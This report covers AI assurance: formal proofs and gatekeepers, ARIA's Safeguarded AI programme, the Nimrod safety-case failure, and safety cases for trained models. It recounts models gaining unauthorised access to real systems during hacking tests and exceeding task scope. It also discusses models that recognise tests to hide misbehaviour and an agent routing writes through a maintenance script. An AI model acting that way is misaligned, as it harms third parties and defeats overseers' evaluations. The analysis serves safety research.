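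In the drone example, moving the problem helps because the new question is much easier. Instead of asking whether a network with billions of weights would ever fly the drone across the fence, an engineer has to ask how quickly the drone can brake, which a few test flights in different winds could largely answer. Moving the problem doesn't help when the new question is no easier than the old one, as with the effect of a chatbot on an election.

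Omohundro replies that every engineering discipline deals with a complicated world, and that engineers choose designs they can analyse. For example, chip designers follow rules that keep their circuits within the range where simple models work. This is co-design applied to the environment. An airport could clear a wide strip beside its fence and ban drones in high winds, and the two-number model would then be adequate. Railways already keep people and cars off most of their track, but nobody can control how the public talks to a chatbot in the same way.

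Hatfield-Dodds has since complained that advocates describe closed, well-understood settings when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but general-purpose AI when they discuss why it matters. Hatfield-Dodds also considers plans for run-time monitoring inconsistent, since a system with a real guarantee would not need it. The first complaint is fair for several of the proposals, although different people often make the arguments about feasibility and importance. The second is weaker because the guarantee about the drone holds only if it brakes as assumed, and the operator uses monitoring to check whether it does. Aircraft makers likewise keep testing software after proving properties of it.

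The talk raises a different objection to proposals that would confine AI to writing verified software. Hatfield-Dodds expects such software to perform worse than machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best. A system that only answers questions is also easy to turn into one that acts, because a user can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and carry out the answer. Omohundro agrees, and treats this as a reason to secure the infrastructure that such an agent would attack. This makes proofs about that infrastructure more important than any restriction on the model.

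### How the two sides fare against past projects

Engineers who have obtained formal guarantees mostly started with a specification that somebody could write down. The zlib format and common encryption algorithms have published standards, and the rules of C define what counts as a run-time error. The AWS team had no existing specification and found it laborious to recover one. None of these projects needed a formal definition of harm or deception.

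The properties proved were also narrow. The A340's flight-control program makes no run-time errors, and SeKVM keeps one customer's data from another. Theorems about physical behaviour, or something close to it, used very simple models. Astrée's analysis assumed a range for each sensor and a flight of no more than ten hours. These assumptions were a sound over-approximation of the aircraft's environment and precise enough to remove every alarm, so Ammann's idea works when a program receives information about the outside world through a limited set of measurements.

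The xv6 project suggests how hard it would be to build a more detailed model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's model of a computer contained a serious error, even though people had designed such machines and published a standard for them. A model of an immune system or a financial market would probably contain more errors, and researchers would have fewer ways to test it. But tests against other machines exposed the xv6 error, and the researchers could correct it. Dickson is right that a proof can't establish that its model is accurate, but engineers can combine proof with experiments, as the drone's owners would.

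A developer could replace the AI model without repeating any proof about the gatekeeper, which is a large advantage when new models appear every few months. But the world model would need revising whenever the relevant part of the world changed. The PikeOS team could freeze a copy of the kernel's code while they finished their proof, but a power grid keeps changing, sometimes without anyone telling the people who maintain the model, as when customers install solar panels.

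The advocates have been most clearly right about how much work proofs take, which AI agents greatly reduced for xv6 and for the libraries that Anthropic and Theorem verified. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. General-purpose language models wrote a program and a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in a verified form of Rust and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a great deal since then.

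But people had already supplied the specifications in that benchmark. Making proofs easier to produce does little to answer Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, whose main objections concern the specification and the world model. Ammann makes the related point in the 2026 plan that trust will rest mainly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. AI can draft those too, but people then have to review them, and that review was already demanding for xv6.

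Past projects suggest that gatekeepers are feasible for actions whose effects depend on a few measurable quantities, and that engineers can prove things about the software that confines an AI system. They provide no evidence that engineers could soon guarantee that a general-purpose model won't deceive or manipulate people. Tegmark and Omohundro may be right that only proof can guarantee safety, but such a proof may still be impossible.

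### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing these ideas since 2024 in a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. According to Ammann's plan, the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

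The programme had three parts. The first would develop languages for world models and specifications, along with software to check proofs. In early 2025, ARIA offered £14.2 million for the software and its user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. In the second part, a non-profit organisation would receive another £18 million to train AI systems to use these tools. In the third, research teams would apply the results to problems such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA had funded nine of these teams by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

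ARIA has since abandoned much of this plan. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled the £18 million competition and put the money into the tools instead. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would probably have chosen no winner, because ordinary frontier models seemed likely to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon anyway.

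ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, though existing projects could continue to their scheduled end. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, these applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. That made sense while ARIA could still hope that developers might keep high-risk models from general release. Frontier models advanced faster than ARIA had projected, and it concluded that this hope had proved false. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. By May 2026, Ammann's plan described timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely, and the programme turned to making society's existing systems harder to attack.

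Its first target is cybersecurity. ARIA argues that software is unusually suitable for proof because an attacker on a network can only send bits to a machine, so engineers can in principle describe everything the attacker might do. This definition of an attack excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide. In effect, ARIA has moved to the field where the world model is easiest to write, since most of it describes a computer. The move is consistent with what the critics said about feasibility, although ARIA attributes it to the speed of AI progress.

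ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. Under the call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, then an independent red team that has been able to watch the work attacks it for a week. In the last week, the team reviews the results and chooses its next target. Teams typically have two to four people and can spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. ARIA pays for the attacks because a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit a real line of attack, and the trusted computing base may fail in use. HACMS tested its helicopter for similar reasons.

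Some of these components would be retrofits. Dalrymple's preferred first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over private wires now use the internet. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting applications, also suggests components that operators can add at the edge of an existing network. Such a firewall would protect old equipment without the equipment itself having to be verified, provided all traffic passes through the firewall. It could not check whether a correctly authorised command was sensible.

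By December 2026, ARIA had announced the eight projects but had reported neither results from their red-team tests nor a gatekeeper controlling a general-purpose AI model. The most advanced physical application ARIA describes is in pharmaceutical supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the supply process and is working with companies to test systems that use them. ARIA's *Funded projects* also includes an active Oxford project closer to the original aim, on the formal certification of AI agents. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

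## Safety cases for models that are already trained

AI developers release models without a gatekeeper or a proof, and some publish documents explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. The most detailed of these resemble the safety cases that engineers write for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft. A safety case can draw on test results, operating records and expert judgement as well as proofs, so it suits a system that nobody can prove safe as a whole. However, one bad assumption can undermine the case even if the rest of the evidence is good.

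### How a safety case works

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "this aircraft is acceptably safe for reconnaissance flights". This is too broad to check directly, so the author splits it into narrower claims that would together establish it. One might be that any fire on board will go out before it does serious damage. The author keeps splitting until each claim is narrow enough to test, inspect or prove, and explains at every split why the narrower claims are sufficient. The result is a tree with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves.

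A critic can dispute the evidence for a claim, or accept all the evidence and dispute how the claim was split into subclaims. For example, tests may show that every fire extinguisher on an aircraft works, but this doesn't establish that the aircraft is protected against fire if one compartment has no extinguisher.

Engineers who write a safety case while designing an aircraft can fix a gap in fire protection by adding an extinguisher to the drawings. If they find the same gap once the aircraft is in service, they may have to ground the fleet. The people who commissioned the case usually want to keep flying, and the engineers writing it have decades of documents to search for support for its claims. They can easily end up collecting reasons to believe a conclusion that everyone reached before they started.

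### Nimrod XV230

This happened with the Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published its findings in 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) writes that leaking fuel touched a pipe at about 400 degrees. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

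The Ministry of Defence commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod from the aircraft's manufacturer about 30 years after the fleet entered service. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that 40% of the risks had not been closed off or properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed XV230. The case did not address the missing fire suppression, although the danger of having fuel so close to a hot pipe was obvious. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

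The Haddon-Cave review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked. Fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to treat the leaks as normal. The RAF had also begun flying the aircraft more intensively in the late 1990s, and the airframes were ageing because the ministry repeatedly postponed their retirement. The early decades were therefore little guide to how an old Nimrod would perform over Afghanistan. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the review called the safety case work "archaeological" because the team searched for old design documents instead of making a fresh analysis.

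Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the ministry keep them, because they give people a structure for anticipating and reducing risks. He also concluded that a competent case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. If he is right, a case written 30 years late can work, as long as the people writing it look for hazards instead of reassurance.

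To bring this about, Haddon-Cave recommends that the documents be short, that people who operate the equipment help write them, and that they be renamed "risk cases". He also endorses advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, not to try to "reverse engineer" the case that engineers should have written during development. For an old system, they recommend identifying the hazards and any inadequate controls, and arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe.

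A safety case is harder to write for a trained model than for an old aircraft. An engineer who looked into the right compartment of a Nimrod could see the fuel system and the hot pipe. Nobody can yet find a comparable hazard by inspecting a large model's weights, so the safety case has to rely much more on how the model has behaved so far.

### An agent that edits a company's files

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to keep its product manuals up to date. The manuals are in one folder on a file server, and the agent is allowed to change anything in that folder. The company's top claim is that the agent will not cause serious harm through its access to the server during the next year. A simple safety case might support this with four further claims.

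| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot write outside its permitted folder | A proof that the server enforces its access settings, and a check of those settings | Another program with wider access that acts on the folder's contents |
| The company can undo any edit | Regular trials of restoring old versions from storage that the agent cannot change | Someone acts on a bad edit before the company undoes it |
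| The agent's permitted edits are harmless | Tests on realistic requests, and monitoring in use | Requests unlike those in the tests, or a model that recognises tests |
| There is no other route to serious harm | A review by people who know how the company uses its files | A route that nobody thought of |

The first claim can rest on verified access control, an example of partitioning, so it would still hold if the company switched to another model. But it also depends on the rest of the server. For example, an old maintenance program might run every night with administrator rights and execute any script it finds in the manuals folder. The agent could then write a script in its folder that changes files elsewhere when the maintenance program runs it. The theorem would remain true, because the agent itself never wrote outside the folder. Somebody has to find the maintenance program and remove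 or restrict it.

The third claim has no such theorem because nobody can formally define a harmless edit. This is a specification gap like the one for honesty. If the agent changes a maximum pressure from 3.0 bar to 30 bar, it has written a valid number in a file it is allowed to edit. The company could use a small verified program to reject any change the agent makes to tables of safety limits, so a person would have to update them. This would let the company prove one important part of the claim instead of testing it, but it would still depend on tests and monitoring for other edits, such as rewritten instructions.

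### What a run of clean trials shows

Suppose the company tries the agent on *n* independent requests, chosen in the same way that real requests will arise, and finds no harmful edits. If the agent makes a harmful edit with probability *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For small *p*, this is about e<sup>−*np*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about

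3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of 3,000 clean trials would be less than 5%. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about one in 630.

Whether one harmful edit in 1,000 is good enough depends on the use. If the agent makes 200 edits a day, that rate would mean about one harmful edit every five working days. The company might accept this if it can undo every harmful edit, but not if some would injure a customer before they were undone.

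Much lower rates require far more trials, such as the three billion failure-free flight hours needed to support the aviation target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined ways around the problem and found that none worked. One was to combine several programs written by separate teams, but such programs often fail on the same difficult inputs. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 trials and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million trials. If the second instead fails in a tenth of the cases that defeat the first, both fail once in 10,000. Engineers would have to test the combination to measure that rate, which takes the many trials they had hoped to avoid.

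AI developers can test faster than aircraft manufacturers because they can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies could complete three billion one-minute trials in about two days. But the developer would need billions of distinct, realistic tasks, since 3,000 variations on 30 requests may reveal little more than 30 trials would. The developer would also have to judge the results. If an automatic judge wrongly flagged one harmless result in 10,000, people would have 300,000 false alarms to examine. If the judge missed half of the real failures, the bound would double to 6/*n*, and the trials would provide no information about any kind of failure that the judge always missed.

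Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that someone who knows only that a system has run without failure for a certain time should give it about an even chance of running that long again without failure. After *n* clean trials, the chance that the next *m* are all clean is roughly *n*/(*n* + *m*). The company with 3,000 clean trials would therefore have about even odds that its next 3,000 edits, or three weeks of work, would all be clean. To be 99% confident about those three weeks, it would need almost 300,000 clean trials. An engineer can justify greater confidence with other evidence, such as a proof or a very simple design, but most of the argument then depends on that evidence.

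All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. Suppose 2% of real requests are of a kind that never appeared in the trials, perhaps because they come from a new department, and the agent mishandles 10% of them. Its overall failure rate would be one in 500, twice the bound, and more trials of the old kind would not reveal this.

The assumption also fails if a model recognises tests and behaves well only during them. Such a model could pass any number of trials, and the company would still have no estimate of how it behaves in use. Aircraft control software does not usually behave differently when it is being tested, so engineers using older assurance methods did not have to deal with this problem.

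### The arguments developers make

Developers mostly offer three arguments that a trained model is safe: it lacks the capability to cause the harm, safeguards would stop it, or its behaviour is trustworthy. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses all three. Its section on misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals the developer did not intend, divides the argument into eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that the list of threats is sufficient, which corresponds to the last row of the file-editing case.

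The **capability** argument is attractive because it does not depend on what a model would choose to do, as long as the model isn't deliberately underperforming in tests. But it needs tests that are too hard for the model. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

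The argument also becomes outdated as models improve. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of AI automating AI research. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

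Developers use safeguards such as monitoring what their models do, restricting what they can access, and blocking some requests and actions. Tests can show how well a safeguard works when it is running, but a safety case also has to establish that it is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological-weapons requests in May 2025, but the filters did not cover the contractor chats until April 2026. Tests of the filters' accuracy could not have revealed this gap.

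Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes another false assumption. Claude models were taking hacking tests in what they had been told was a simulation without internet access. An evaluation partner had misconfigured the tests, so they were connected to the internet, and in four incidents the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of the incidents by first searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, so Anthropic widened it to about 481 million and found no others as serious. If a safety case had stated the assumption that the test environment was offline, a reviewer could have asked for evidence, and an engineer could have checked by trying to reach an outside website.

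**Trustworthy behaviour.** *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. The evidence is Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Anthropic considers each moderate evidence and the combination stronger. That is reasonable if the four can be wrong for different reasons. However, if the models recognise tests, the experience with earlier models and the behaviour assessment could both be misleading in the same way.

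Some tests have produced direct evidence against a general claim of trustworthiness. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. Because the institute had asked it to hack and the safeguards in Anthropic's general-release models were off, this rate is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. But the runs show that it does not reliably stay within the limits of a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in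 pursuit of a narrow task.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes similar sources of evidence about behaviour, namely fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. It also discusses whether test results carry over to real use and whether models can tell the two apart.

Artificial test conditions do not affect a record of use without serious incidents. In a March 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, although it found several of the supporting claims weak (METR, 2026). METR relied partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. This record is good evidence against frequent and conspicuous harm but, like the Nimrod's 30 years, it provides little evidence about a rare combination of circumstances, or about a later model with more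 capability and wider access. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over test recognition, which METR thought might have weakened the assessment of the model's behaviour.

### METR's review of the August report

Anthropic's August report put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low", up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July, but they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

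METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This criticism matters more than METR's agreement, because a method that would have given the same answer if the risk were higher provides little reason to believe that answer. The part of the argument that METR accepted will also weaken as models become more capable.

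The private version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from these examples that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader who saw only the public report would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Even so, the report received much more scrutiny than the Nimrod case, which the Ministry of Defence accepted with little challenge. For the November review of automated research, METR had access to extensive private data beyond the report.

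In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders should concentrate on checking safety cases. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute and leave out important questions. Cotra would rather have investigators form hypotheses about the risk, look for new evidence, and publish as much of it as possible so that others can judge it. This would help counter the habit of searching for supporting evidence that ruined the Nimrod safety case, because an investigator with no claim to defend can more easily pursue an inconvenient result. But whoever decides whether to release a model still needs an argument that connects the evidence to the risk.

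### Assurance for components that nobody understands

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby recommend making such arguments more rigorous by recording "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and answering each one or admitting that it remains open. In the file-editing case, "an old maintenance program may run scripts from this folder" is a defeater. Looking for defeaters systematically makes it harder for authors to collect only favourable evidence.

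They also recommend asking how much more likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a trustworthy model would pass an honesty test 99% of the time, and an untrustworthy one that recognised the test would pass 98% of the time. A pass is then only 1.01 times as likely from the trustworthy model, so it is very weak evidence of trustworthiness. Now suppose an engineer tries a hundred different ways to write outside the agent's folder, and a faulty configuration would block them all only 10% of the time. If every attempt fails, that result is ten times as likely from a correct configuration as from a faulty one.

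In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby explain that traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of every critical component, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore prefer to reduce the trust placed in the AI component by surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can understand. But a part that guards a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning too. For such cases, they suggest several different methods of perception, each restricted to a narrow range of conditions. A developer who followed this advice would base as much of the safety case as possible on claims like "the model cannot write outside its permitted folder" and give the model only the access that these claims allow.

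### What to do before training

Developers could strengthen the remaining claims about behaviour by planning the safety case before training the model. They could write down the claims, along with the test results that would make them delay or restrict a release. They would still face pressure to release the model, but they would find it harder to reinterpret a bad result after spending a large sum on training.

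Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on alignment benchmarks. A developer can reduce this doubt by keeping some tests away from everyone who makes training decisions, and by recording which of the other tests influenced those decisions. These records would also help reviewers decide how much weight to give each test result.

Training records are useful for similar reasons. When METR reviewed the 2025 pilot report, it asked Anthropic how the company had trained its models. The questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about whether its training methods might make the models' written reasoning harder to monitor reliably. A developer who logged every data source and reward, and saved intermediate versions of the model, could answer such questions from those records instead of from memory. Reviewers could also test the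 intermediate versions to find when a bad behaviour first appeared and what the developer had changed just before.

Developers can measure how well their audits work by deliberately training some models with hidden faults, much as s2n's engineers kept faulty code to check their proofs. If auditors who don't know which models are faulty find 40 of 50 planted faults, a developer might estimate that the audits detect 80% of faults. The bound from *n* clean trials would then be about 3/(0.8*n*) instead of 3/*n*. The 80% estimate is probably optimistic, because accidental faults may be harder to recognise than planted ones.

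Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a more ambitious plan from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety. The plan is to record structure in a model as it forms during training. Researchers would use this record to calculate how often the finished model will fail on a given range of inputs, without having to observe a failure. The developer could then train the model further to reduce the estimated failure rate. If this worked, it would avoid the 3/*n* limit, because the calculation would be based on the algorithm the model had learned and not on a sample of its answers. The result would be an estimate, not a proof, and researchers would still need to describe the inputs and define failure. Winer presents the plan as a hope, and several of its main parts don't exist yet.

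After a model is trained, a developer can still write new tests, plant faults in copies of it and restrict what it can access. But if nobody kept the intermediate versions of the model or a list of the tests that influenced training, the developer may be unable to reconstruct them.
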